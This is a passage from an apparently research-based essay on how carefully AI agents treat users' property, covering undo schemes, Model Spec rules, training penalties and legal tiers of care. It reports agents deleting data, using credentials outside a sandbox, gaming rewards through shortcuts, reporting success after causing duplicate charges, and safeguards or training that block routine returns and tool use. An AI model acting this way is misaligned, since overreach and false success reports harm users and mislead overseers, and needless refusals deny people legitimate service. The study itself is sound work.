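An exact inverse scores as high as the author's confidence in it. An inverse that works only under a certain condition scores the same if the condition holds, and 0 if it doesn't. Compensation scores less, because something is lost:

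score = confidence × (1 − loss)

Actions that use something up or have effects outside the system score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the proposed action if that score is below 0.80, or if it can't find a complete sequence.

Suppose the author is 0.95 confident that cancelling a booking will undo it, and sets the loss from the cancellation fee at 0.10. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so the agent may book. If the loss is 0.20, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the booking. POLAR doesn't test the undo sequence by running it, so a mistake in the notes can let a harmful action through.

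Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped weaker models with airline bookings, where Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.29 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Qwen3.5 27B, which had the best airline score without POLAR, fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

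The shop results were worse. The score of one model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered goods and 103 of its attempts to exchange them, because the notes listed these as effects outside the system. Returns and exchanges are routine requests, and many of the blocked ones were probably legitimate. A refusal can also have permanent effects. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, a customer whom the agent turns away on the last day may never get a refund.

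It isn't even clear that looking for a way to undo each action helped in the airline test. In a separate test with the small model Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised the score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080. Perhaps a weak agent makes so many wrong changes that blocking almost every change improves its score. The scores measure whether the agent finished its task correctly, and nobody checked how many of the blocked actions would have done harm.

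### The television season without a backup

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had wiped a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere. Örn (2026), relaying the story in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, wrote that the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes, and that many hundreds of days' work was lost.

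The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and denied that AI was involved. It found that a person had deleted the season by mistake and that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so the production could edit the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

The case is still useful for judging these classifications, because the deletion would have had the same consequences whoever or whatever carried it out. With a working backup, the season could have been restored. Without one, people had to edit it again, which puts the deletion in Waghmare and Sufi's "hard to recover" class. If the raw footage had also been deleted, the loss would have been irreversible. The same command can therefore belong in three classes, depending on whether a backup or the raw footage survives.

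AI agents have caused similar losses. Tom's Hardware reported that one from Google wiped a user's entire drive after misinterpreting a request to clear a cache. The user tried a recovery program, but it couldn't restore any pictures, videos or other media files. Baude got his syllabus back thanks to Dropbox, not because Claude had chosen a way of deleting it that was easier to undo.

Waghmare and Sufi found that whether closing a browser tab can be undone also depends on the surroundings. They typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting. Closing a tab may therefore destroy a half-written letter or do no harm, and an agent can't tell which from the tool's name.

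A classification can allow for this by requiring the software to check for a saved copy before each risky action. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the agent's edit didn't go ahead when the software couldn't make a copy. But a saved copy may not work, so for something as valuable as a finished television season, it would make sense to restore part of the backup before letting anyone, human or AI, delete the original.

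### Restoring the agent, but not the world

Research on AI agents has paid little attention to rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27, about 6%, included any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

Even the 27 include some fairly modest kinds of undoing. An agent might correct its own memory, back out of a half-finished job, or reverse an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say that reversing outside effects is rarer still. Their count covers research rather than the products people use, and the principal may well have a recycle bin or online backup that no paper on agents mentions, though these protect files much better than money or mail.

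Rolling back only the agent can make matters worse. Suppose an agent pays a bill at 10:05, and its operator restores it to its state at 10:00. The agent no longer has a record of the payment and may pay again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that this can happen with current rollback software. Ordinary programs prevent duplicate payments by giving each request a key, so that the bank can recognise a repeat. A language model writes its request afresh each time, and if the wording or format changes, the key may no longer match.

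They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

Wang and colleagues had Claude examine 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 35 runs, Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough to recover. In 56, it judged that the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Most of these agents were answering research questions, so the figures may not carry over to agents that handle files and accounts, where there is more to repair outside the agent.

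### Undoable by whom, at what cost and how soon?

An action may be reversible for the agent but not for its principal, or the other way round, and relative reachability does not account for this difference. Waghmare and Sufi's second condition for R1 addresses this by requiring that the principal can restore the earlier state without help.

But people can disagree about whether the conditions hold. Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original label. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable. He agreed with one of those labels and rated the other 30 tools as harder to undo. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change, or who would have to carry out the recovery. Sufi is one of the two people behind the classification, so others would probably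 find it at least as hard to apply.

The money or time needed to undo an action causes a similar problem, because it can be hard to predict. A $15 cancellation fee is known in advance, so a principal can decide whether it is acceptable. Re-editing a television season takes months of work, and it is hard to say beforehand how many. Some harm also happens before the action is undone. If an agent takes down a shop's website on its busiest day and restores it perfectly an hour later, the shop still loses an hour of sales.

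An action can often be undone only for a limited time. If a service keeps deleted files for 30 days, for example, a deletion becomes irreversible after that. This is a good reason for the rule that an agent should tell its principal after an R1 action. Otherwise the principal might not notice the loss until the files can no longer be restored.

Undoing an action late can also destroy other people's work. Suppose an agent edits the first paragraph of a shared document in the morning, and a colleague improves the last paragraph in the afternoon. If the principal restores the morning's copy that evening, the colleague's changes disappear. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files, and restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on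 the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged.

The same problem appeared in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and undoing the agent's step deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only those two states would have scored this as a perfect recovery.

### Leaked secrets and ordinary emails

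Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because no backup can make someone forget what they have read. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction.

Each view is right about some emails. If an agent tells guests that dinner is at seven when it is at eight, a second email fixes the mistake. If it sends a medical letter to the wrong Anna, a correction can't undo the disclosure. An email's class ought to depend on its content and recipient, but judging those requires understanding that the agent may have lacked when it chose the wrong Anna. Treating every outside email as irreversible is cruder but safer.

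Actions that look harmless can also leak secrets. An agent that visits a web page may put private information in the address it requests, and whoever runs the page can read it. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats every tool that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read any data, except when the tool sends to approved destinations. They applied this rule to recordings of agents that attackers had manipulated, and examined 29 successful attacks that they could link to a particular action. The software would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 under a rule of asking before anything that changes data. All 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as possible leaks.

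Grading care this way is difficult because many irreversible actions are exactly what the principal wants. An email the principal asked the agent to send is as impossible to recall as a leaked one. Like the basic form of relative reachability, the classes measure how hard an action is to undo, but not how much anyone would want to undo it.

Waghmare and Sufi reply that they intend reversibility to be used alongside permission and the seriousness of the possible harm. A principal who says "send this to Anna" has given the explicit permission that R4 requires. That answer is reasonable for a single email whose text and recipient the principal has seen, but less so for "deal with my inbox", which may involve forty emails the principal hasn't read.

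If the agent asks about each of these actions, the principal may start approving without reading. In recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, Waghmare and Sufi's software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Simply asking before any change would have produced 1,895 requests, so the five classes didn't spare the principal any questions. The software would have interrupted the agent at least once in 651 of the 770 harmless runs in which it had completed its task. Saving copies first removed only one of the 1,904 requests, since few of the actions were edits to private files.

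A more promising reply is to change the tools. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better model can't unsend an email, but a developer can add ways to cancel, make actions reversible by default, or arrange a job so that the irreversible steps come last. A mail program could hold the agent's forty emails in the outbox until the evening, so that the principal can read them together and stop any that are wrong. The agent then needs to ask once instead of forty times, though Anna gets her answer a few hours later.

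## How carefully do today's agents treat users' property?

Holding an agent's emails until the evening gives the principal time to catch a bad one, but a lot still depends on the agent's own habits, such as checking a folder before emptying it. AI companies write down the habits they want and train their models to have them. In recent tests, the best models nearly always checked before repeating an action that might already have worked, and a training penalty cut one small model's harmful commands by about 80%. But agents showed no sign of taking more care when an action was irreversible, and they rarely reported the duplicates they caused.

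### OpenAI's written rules

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example of a model misunderstanding its task. A user asks the model to clean up the desktop, and it deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). Two rules in the Model Spec are meant to prevent this sort of mistake.

One rule requires the agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers what the agent may try to do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Before booking a business trip to London, for instance, the agent proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and waits for the user to agree. It must then keep to the scope even if going outside it seems better for the user. Every scope also expires at a set time, like the loan in Holt's example of a horse lent for a month. The rule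 resembles bailment's rule on departures from agreed terms.

The other rule tells the agent to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. (OpenAI counts even the money and time a task requires as side effects.) The agent should prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it might save a copy, do a trial run, or write down how to repair any damage. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead.

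OpenAI prefers steps the agent can reverse over steps the user would have to reverse. This saves the user work, but it differs from Waghmare and Sufi's condition that the principal can restore everything without help. An agent that moves the only copy of a file to a server only the agent can open could satisfy OpenAI's preference but would fail Waghmare and Sufi's test.

Under both rules, the level of care doesn't depend on who benefits or who pays, so a free user and a subscriber have the same protection on paper. OpenAI also forbids its models from pursuing revenue for the company. If a free user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the model should point out that the free plan may be enough.

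Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, agents should take more care when more is at stake. When a user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimise the "expected irreversible costs" of misunderstanding them. An expected cost is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, which is the P × L in Learned Hand's formula. In this respect, OpenAI's approach is more like the single standard in the Indian Contract Act than the three tiers.

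### The October 2026 revision

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a revised Model Spec. The new version has five underlying values, including harm minimisation and care, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. An appeal to professional norms might justify expecting more of an agent that does an accountant's work, just as the court in *Wilson v Brett* expected a skilled rider to use his skill, but it doesn't make the standard depend on payment.

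In its updated Model Spec, OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from the "root" level, which no user or developer can override, to the "user" level, which a user can override explicitly (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz was sad to see this, although he relays an assessment by the AI model Opus that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do.

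Bailment is similar in that owners and holders can usually agree on a lower standard of care. But the person who lowers the standard for an AI agent may not be the owner. Under the 2025 rules, a developer who builds an app on OpenAI's models can also override user-level rules, and Mowshowitz describes the hierarchy as fundamentally unchanged. The developer of a free app could therefore probably tell the model to delete files without asking, and the app's users might never see that instruction.

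Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the difference has, if anything, grown.

Written rules only describe what a company wants. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and in March 2026 *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests to measure how well they do. Anthropic has tested whether its models stay within a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026. These percentages include cases where the model damaged nothing. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had also used a credential it came across.

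### A penalty for destructive commands

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, used a training penalty to make language models more careful. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and deals with customer service on people's behalf. Such an agent can get a good result by improper means, such as skipping a bank's identity checks. If its training rewards only the result, it may learn to take such shortcuts more often, because they tend to raise the success rate.

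Li and Shi kept the reward for the result and added a program that checks every action against fixed rules. The program subtracts λ points when the agent breaks a rule, for instance by running a command that wipes a folder, and adds points when the agent takes a step that a rule requires. The penalty applies to the offending command instead of the whole attempt, so training makes that command less likely in that situation. Unlike the penalties in impact regularization, this one needs no baseline or impact measure, but somebody has to write the rules.

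The penalty also lets the model learn from failed attempts. During training, the model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail, and two of them also wipe a folder. If only success is rewarded, every attempt scores 0, the same as the average, and the model learns nothing. With a one-point penalty for wiping the folder, the scores are −1, −1, 0 and 0, and the average is −0.5. The two harmless failures are now above average, so training reinforces them.

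Li and Shi express this using variance, which measures how much the attempts in a group differ:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² × Var(Φ) + 2β × Cov(O, Φ)

R is the total reward, O is the score for the outcome, Φ is the score for how the agent got there, and β is the weight on Φ. The last term depends on whether O and Φ rise and fall together. When every attempt fails, O doesn't vary, so the first and last terms are zero and the model can learn only from differences in Φ. In the example, where β is 1, the remaining term is 0.25.

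The first tests of the method used simulated system administration and customer service. The rules included reading something before changing it and not repeating a request that somebody had just refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. With the full method, agents still solved most tasks and almost never broke the rules.

A harder test used TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into an isolated computer system. The penalty covered commands that did things such as delete a folder and its contents or delete a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

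| | Reward for outcome only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

With the penalty, the agent committed about one violation for every 20 productive actions, compared with nearly one for every productive action without it, so it had not simply stopped working. It solved fewer tasks with the penalty, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. Both versions failed nearly all the tasks, so this experiment can't show whether a capable agent would have to give up some success to be more careful. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation.

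### Why a penalty isn't enough

Agents penalized for breaking rules but not rewarded for success solved no tasks in any training run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid breaking a rule. An impact penalty has the same effect when its weight, λ, is too high.

Li and Shi recommend penalising only specific harmful actions, never a lack of progress, and giving credit for the correct alternative. The agent can learn from that credit only if it tries the alternative at least once. In one of their tests, an agent had to read an access list and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. Agents that learned only from rewards never found the steps, and stating the rule in the prompt didn't help. After a single demonstration, they succeeded every time. Similarly, an agent that never saves a copy before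 deleting a file can't earn credit for doing so until somebody shows it how.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, had less success with examples of what not to do. They built a simulated office in which each tool has a label for its effect:

- A "pure" tool only calculates something, such as the date of next Friday.
- A "read" tool looks at stored information without changing it.
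- A "write" tool makes a change that somebody can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
- A "destructive" tool makes a change that nobody can take back. It deletes data, moves money or reaches other people.

This scheme labels sending an email as destructive because the recipient has read it. Waghmare and Sufi also classify it as destructive. The agent must get the user's confirmation before using a destructive tool, read the current state before changing it, and avoid repeating an action that would have a further effect, such as sending the same email again. A program replays the agent's actions and checks them against the labels, so no person or AI model has to judge whether the agent was careful.

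Before training, Qwen3-4B deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Training on correct examples raised the share of tasks it completed from 53% to 99%. On an online shop whose tools it had never used, the share rose from 74% to 83%. Kovalenko and Redchych then trained some versions further to avoid specific mistakes, such as deleting without confirmation. These versions did no better than one trained only on correct examples.

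That result is compatible with Li and Shi's, because they penalised what the agent did in its own attempts, while Kovalenko and Redchych used a fixed set of bad examples. Both experiments suggest that trainers need to show an agent careful behaviour as well as discourage carelessness.

The agent's efficiency carried over to new tools better than its care did. It had learned to ask before using tools with particular names, and it asked much less often when the names changed. It normally saw each tool's name, description and inputs, but not the label for the tool's effect. Adding these labels to the descriptions made it only slightly more likely to ask about unfamiliar tools. A trained rule may therefore cover fewer unlisted situations than its designers hope.

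Some test tasks didn't make clear which contact the user meant, as with the letter for one of two Annas. The agents also failed to ask in these cases, and none of the trained versions learned to do so.

Training can also make an agent too cautious. Public collections of training examples often include refusals to use a tool, and training on them cut a small model's accuracy on one part of a standard tool-use test from 88% to 31%. After Kovalenko and Redchych filtered out the refusals, accuracy recovered to 85%.

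### Paying the same bill twice

An agent can also harm its principal by repeating a correct action. Suppose it charges a customer's card and gets no response from the payment service. The charge may have failed, or it may have gone through and the confirmation got lost. The agent risks charging the customer twice if it tries again, and not charging them at all if it doesn't.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, September 2026) tested how agents deal with this problem. This Li works at Microsoft and had no part in the RLVP experiments. Li built six simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and posting announcements, deliberately introduced faults, and kept a ledger of what each service actually did. The tests covered nine models and 25,930 runs.

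The table shows how often five of the models duplicated an action. The first column of results covers faults where the agent could find out what had happened by checking immediately. The second covers requests that were still in progress when the agent gave up waiting, and the last covers requests that the network delivered twice.

| Model | Checking settles it | Request still in progress | Delivered twice |
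|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |

More careful agents do better on faults like a timeout where the action goes through but the confirmation is lost. The six most capable models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

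Checking for a charge before retrying doesn't help if the first request is still in progress. The agent sees no charge, concludes that the request failed and sends another, and then both go through. Li proves that an agent can't avoid this by checking alone. A lost request and a slow one look the same until the slow one takes effect. To complete the task when a request is lost, the agent has to resend it at some point. If the first request was only slow and takes effect after that, the request is duplicated.

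Waiting prevents duplicates if the agent knows the longest possible delay, but most services don't publish it. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour before checking still led to duplicates in 16% of runs, and runs averaged 50 minutes.

A better remedy is the request key that ordinary programs use to prevent duplicate payments. When Li let agents use keys for every action that needed one, the agents attached keys in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Wang and colleagues had warned that a language model might not reuse the same key when retrying a request. In Li's tests with slow requests, agents failed to reuse the key only twice. They reused it in 432 retries, none of which caused a duplicate.

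Penalising an agent for every duplicate email would be a poor way to teach it care. If a network delivers an email twice and the mail service doesn't accept idempotency keys, which let it recognise repeats, even a perfectly careful agent will cause a duplicate. A trainer who penalised the agent anyway would be applying something like the strict liability of common carriers, even though the company that runs the mail service is in a better position to prevent the loss.

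### When a safeguard reduces care

The most capable of Li's agents were more careful when they had less information. They duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to check, compared with about 30% of those they could check, excluding requests that the network delivered twice. They usually asked a human operator, who knew what had happened, when they had no way to check, but otherwise they relied on what they saw, even when it was out of date.

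A safeguard had a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol. Li added software described as checking before any identical retry, but it couldn't detect requests in progress either. The model then asked the operator in 3% of runs with slow requests, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%. But the safeguard helped the weakest model, whose overall rate of completing tasks without duplicates rose from 59% to 76%.

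The wording of the task mattered too. Each instruction ended with a request to do everything exactly once. When Li removed it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults the agent could resolve by checking. Most of the increase came from the weaker models. The most capable ones went from 4% to 7%, so much of their care didn't depend on the reminder. Few principals would think to include such a request, so the weaker models are probably less careful in ordinary use than in the main results.

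### Agents that reported success

In 90% of the runs where an agent caused a duplicate, it reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, so a principal who read the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Many of these agents had made an honest mistake. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives an ordinary success message and can't know about the second delivery. But an agent that retried after an error had reason to say that the outcome was uncertain. The 90% figure covers both situations, so it shows that the reports were unreliable but not how often the agents concealed something they could have known.

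Under bailment law, a holder is expected to explain a loss, and an agent's final report would often be useless for that. Li could find the duplicates because the simulated services kept their own ledger. In ordinary use, a provider that logs only what the agent sends would miss a second delivery, since the agent sent the request once. The provider would also need the receiving service's records.

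### Apples and jewels

Joseph Story told a jury that leaving jewels in the street was worse than leaving apples there. These experiments don't test whether agents recognise that sort of difference. Li and Shi count rule violations, Li counts duplicate actions, and Kovalenko and Redchych check whether the agent followed rules about each type of tool. None of these measures accounts for what the principal lost.

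Suppose one agent wipes five folders of temporary files, and another wipes a single folder containing the only copies of a family's photos. If we count destructive commands, the second agent looks five times as careful. Training with the same penalty λ for each violation would also discourage the first agent's behaviour more. As with impact measures, raising λ wouldn't fix this.

Li compared reversible actions with irreversible ones, such as sending an email. Agents repeated an action without checking after an unclear fault in 9.6% of runs where the action was irreversible and 6.3% where it was reversible. The difference could easily be due to chance. Under OpenAI's rules, agents should be more careful with irreversible actions, but these results give no sign that they were. The comparison also doesn't account for how much is at stake, since an unwanted second email might be a minor nuisance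 or might ruin a negotiation.

A researcher could test whether agents take more care with valuable files by giving them the same clean-up task in two folders, one full of old receipts and the other containing a finished thesis. A careful agent should check for copies more often in the folder with the thesis. The researcher could also tell some agents that the user pays for the service and others that it is free, to see whether this changes their behavior.

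In such a test, the agent would need a way to tell how valuable each file is, and real folders often don't provide one. A syllabus for the current term and one from ten years ago may have similar names and nearly the same size. The agent could open both and compare the dates, but it still wouldn't know whether the owner had another copy, so it would sometimes have to ask.

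## Can the tiers of care set the size of a side-effect penalty?

A trainer could use the three tiers of care to set the penalty weight, λ, with a low value for an agent that works for free, 1 for a paid agent, and a high value for an agent that serves its provider's own ends. This scheme appears to be new, and its numbers are invented. In the main example, the lowest tier leads an agent to risk $5,000 of files to save the $15 cost of a copy, while the two higher tiers produce the same careful behaviour. Extra care is well justified when only the provider gains, but free service is a poor reason for less care.

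### Legal duties as goals for AI

Several writers have proposed giving AI agents legal duties, mostly the fiduciary duties that bind people who manage others' affairs, such as trustees and financial advisers. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, comes closest to using a legal standard against side effects. He imagines an investment agent told to maximise a client's wealth at retirement. The agent chooses an extremely risky strategy because the instruction doesn't mention that the client needs enough to live on. A later version aims for a comfortable minimum and makes the client rich on paper, but with assets she can't sell. Nay argues that a term such as "fiduciary duty" supplies the context that a short instruction leaves out.

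Nay tested whether language models understood fiduciary duty, using thousands of test items made from US court opinions. OpenAI's latest model at the time got 78% of them right, and a model from 2020 got 27%. He also suggests using legal judgements as feedback in training. A fiduciary duty can help a trainer decide which changes to penalise, but it doesn't set the size of the penalty.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) connects the duty of care with the accidents that AI safety researchers study, and makes the required prudence depend on the context. *Law-Following AI* goes further, proposing that the law should impose duties on AI agents as broad as those humans have, and should require designers to build agents that obey them. If those duties included the classical tiers of bailment, designers would need some way to make an agent act with "slight" or "great" care, such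 as setting the value of λ.

### Three agents and three tiers

Suppose a provider sorts its agents by who benefits:

- A free assistant tidies a folder of documents. The principal gets a tidy folder and the provider gets no fee, so the agent owes slight care.
- A paid coding agent repairs a program. Both sides benefit, so it owes ordinary care.
- An agent tries out a new compression method on a user's files because the provider wants the performance data. Only the provider benefits, as a borrower does from a free loan, so the agent owes great care.

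The third agent needs the user's permission. Without it, the experiment is a departure from terms, which no amount of care excuses. Agency law is stricter still because, as Riedl and Desai explain, a human agent's duty of loyalty requires everything the agent does within the relationship to be for the principal's benefit. Genasci Smith, Wu and King want a similar duty for AI agents, since developers and the businesses that deploy agents can steer them towards their own interests. The highest tier would therefore apply only if users had knowingly agreed to lend their computers.

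The first two agents are harder to tell apart than they look. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the user, the provider, the platform and the tools all influence what an agent does, and any of them may do so for commercial reasons.

### From a tier to a number

λ is easiest to interpret if the trainer measures everything in dollars. The agent then picks the plan with the highest score:

score = value of the task − cost of precautions − λ × expected loss

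An agent that has decided to do the task takes a precaution if

cost of the precaution < λ × the expected loss it prevents.

When λ is 1, this is Learned Hand's test of negligence. When λ is 0.2, the agent takes a precaution only if it saves more than five times its cost. Skipping such a precaution is very careless, so 0.2 is plausible for slight care. When λ is 5, the agent takes precautions that cost up to five times what they save, as a very prudent person might. The case law doesn't fix these numbers, and 0.1 and 20 would be just as defensible.

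Suppose a task is worth $20 to the principal and involves a folder of files worth $5,000. The agent has a 1% chance of destroying the files, which is an expected loss of $50. Copying them first costs $15 in storage and waiting time, and reduces the chance of permanent loss to 0.01%, which is an expected loss of 50 cents. The agent can also decline the task.

| λ | No copy (20 − 50λ) | Copy first (20 − 15 − 0.5λ) | Decline | What the agent does |
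|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 4.90 | 0 | Skips the copy |
| 1 | −30 | 4.50 | 0 | Makes the copy |
| 5 | −230 | 2.50 | 0 | Makes the copy |
| 20 | −980 | −5 | 0 | Nothing |

The principal's interests don't change with λ. On average, the principal loses $30 per task if the agent skips the copy and gains $4.50 if it makes one. Over 10,000 tasks, an agent with λ at 0.2 would do $200,000 of useful work and destroy about 100 folders, worth $500,000. An agent that made copies would destroy about one folder and leave its principals $45,000 better off. With λ at 20, the agent would do no work, so it would destroy no folders.

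### When a change of tier makes no difference

The agent starts making copies when λ passes 15/49.5, or about 0.3, and stops working when λ passes 5/0.5, or 10. Its behaviour is the same between those two points, so raising λ from 1 for ordinary care to 5 for great care has no effect. Raising it to 20 instead makes the agent stop working. A trainer would have to choose between 5 and 20 without help from the law.

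Overman and Bayati's method of adjusting λ would let the trainer set an acceptable loss rate for each tier, such as 1% for slight care and 0.1% for great care. The trainer would still have to choose those rates and decide which users get which rate.

The thresholds move when costs change. If the copy costs 10 cents instead of $15, the lower threshold falls to about 0.002, so an agent with λ at 0.2 also makes the copy. Copying a folder of ordinary documents usually costs very little, so the tiers would often make no difference to how an agent treats such a folder. They would matter more for a huge video archive, or for physical goods, where a robot that wraps every glass before moving it spends time on each one.

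Great care can also make a difference if a further precaution is available. The agent might spend another $2 restoring the copy to check that it works, which reduces the remaining risk from 0.01% to 0.001%. That saves 45 cents on average, so the agent does it only if λ is above about 4.4. An agent would run the check if it owed great care but not if it owed ordinary care. TV4's backup failed when the broadcaster needed it, so there is some reason to run the check, but at these prices it costs the principal $1.55 more than it saves on average.

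Rare losses make training harder. Suppose a trainer compares eight attempts at the same task and subtracts points only for files the agent actually destroys. Even if all eight attempts skip the copy, there is a 92% chance that none destroys anything. The agent will mostly find that skipping the copy saves $15 and does no harm. With λ at 1, the penalty for the occasional loss outweighs that saving on average, but the agent may need a great many attempts to learn from it.

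The trainer could instead penalise the risk itself on every attempt, but then somebody has to estimate the probability of harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats an AI system's own predictions as evidence of which harms were foreseeable. That makes sense in a lawsuit, but in training, a penalty based on the agent's own estimate would reward it for predicting that nothing would go wrong, so the estimate should come from another source.

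### Should a free agent be less careful?

The principal of the free assistant gets the tidy folder and bears the loss if the files disappear. With λ at 0.2, the assistant counts the principal's gains in full but their losses at a fifth of their value, which nobody would want to do in their own affairs. If the assistant is supposed to act for the principal, λ should be 1, whether or not the principal pays.

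In bailment, the law is lenient with volunteers so that the risk of having to pay doesn't deter them. A model pays no damages, and a lower penalty in training saves it no money. *AI Agents are not ready* objects more generally that legal duties such as care presuppose a motive to protect oneself, which AI agents lack. The incentive arguments therefore apply only to the provider, which decides whether to offer a free service and how much to spend on it.

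The provider's costs partly justify the lowest tier. A company can't spend $15 on a copy for each of millions of free users. If a stricter standard forced it to, it might close the free service, and people who can't afford a subscription would lose their assistant. But the formula already includes the cost of the copy, so there is no need to discount the owner's loss as well.

A provider that won't pay for copies would do better to keep λ at 1 than to make the agent careless. With λ at 1, an agent that can't make a copy compares an average loss of $30 with doing nothing, and declines. It could also tell the principal that a copy costs $15 and ask whether to go ahead. With λ at 0.2, the agent goes ahead and risks the files. So a free agent can be as careful as a paid one while doing fewer things.

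Consumer AI products already work somewhat like this. According to Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a "Pro" or "Plus" subscription generally buys more access and capacity but doesn't change the legal baseline. In some professional markets, especially legal software, providers do accept limited duties towards their customers, because lawyers would otherwise endanger their clients' confidentiality by using the products. These duties depend on the kind of work the customer does, not only on whether the customer pays.

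Grading by payment could also change what companies offer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar problem with specialised agents. If the law expected more of an AI agent built for one field than of a general-purpose agent doing the same work, large developers might avoid building specialised agents, and companies with fewer resources might then build less reliable ones. Similarly, a provider that faced a stricter standard for paid agents could drop its fee and take commission from sellers instead, so that its agents would owe less care even if it earned just as much.

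A company that offers a free agent to make money isn't really acting as a volunteer. The law could count commission, advertising and useful data as payment, but that would move nearly every commercial agent into the middle tier and leave little in the lowest tier except software that hobbyists give away.

A draft US bill would set a single standard rather than tiers. Forkast reports that the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, would require the skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, and that users couldn't waive this duty. The natural equivalent is a λ of 1 for everyone. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) similarly describes negligence law in general as requiring reasonable care, but neither extraordinary nor merely minimal care.

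If agents do need different standards, there are better grounds for them than payment. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that under agency law, human agents owe the care that agents normally take in similar circumstances, and more if they have special skills. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would look at how a company designs and markets an AI system, how the system presents itself, and how far people rely on it. By that test, a free assistant that its provider advertises as a safe place to keep family photos might owe more care than a paid tool that programmers buy as an experiment.

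### When only the provider gains

Now suppose the $20 is the value of the performance data from the compression experiment. The provider gets the data and pays for the copy, and the user gains nothing. With λ at 1, the agent still makes the copy and goes ahead. The provider gains $5 and the user loses 50 cents on average, so the total is positive even though the user is worse off.

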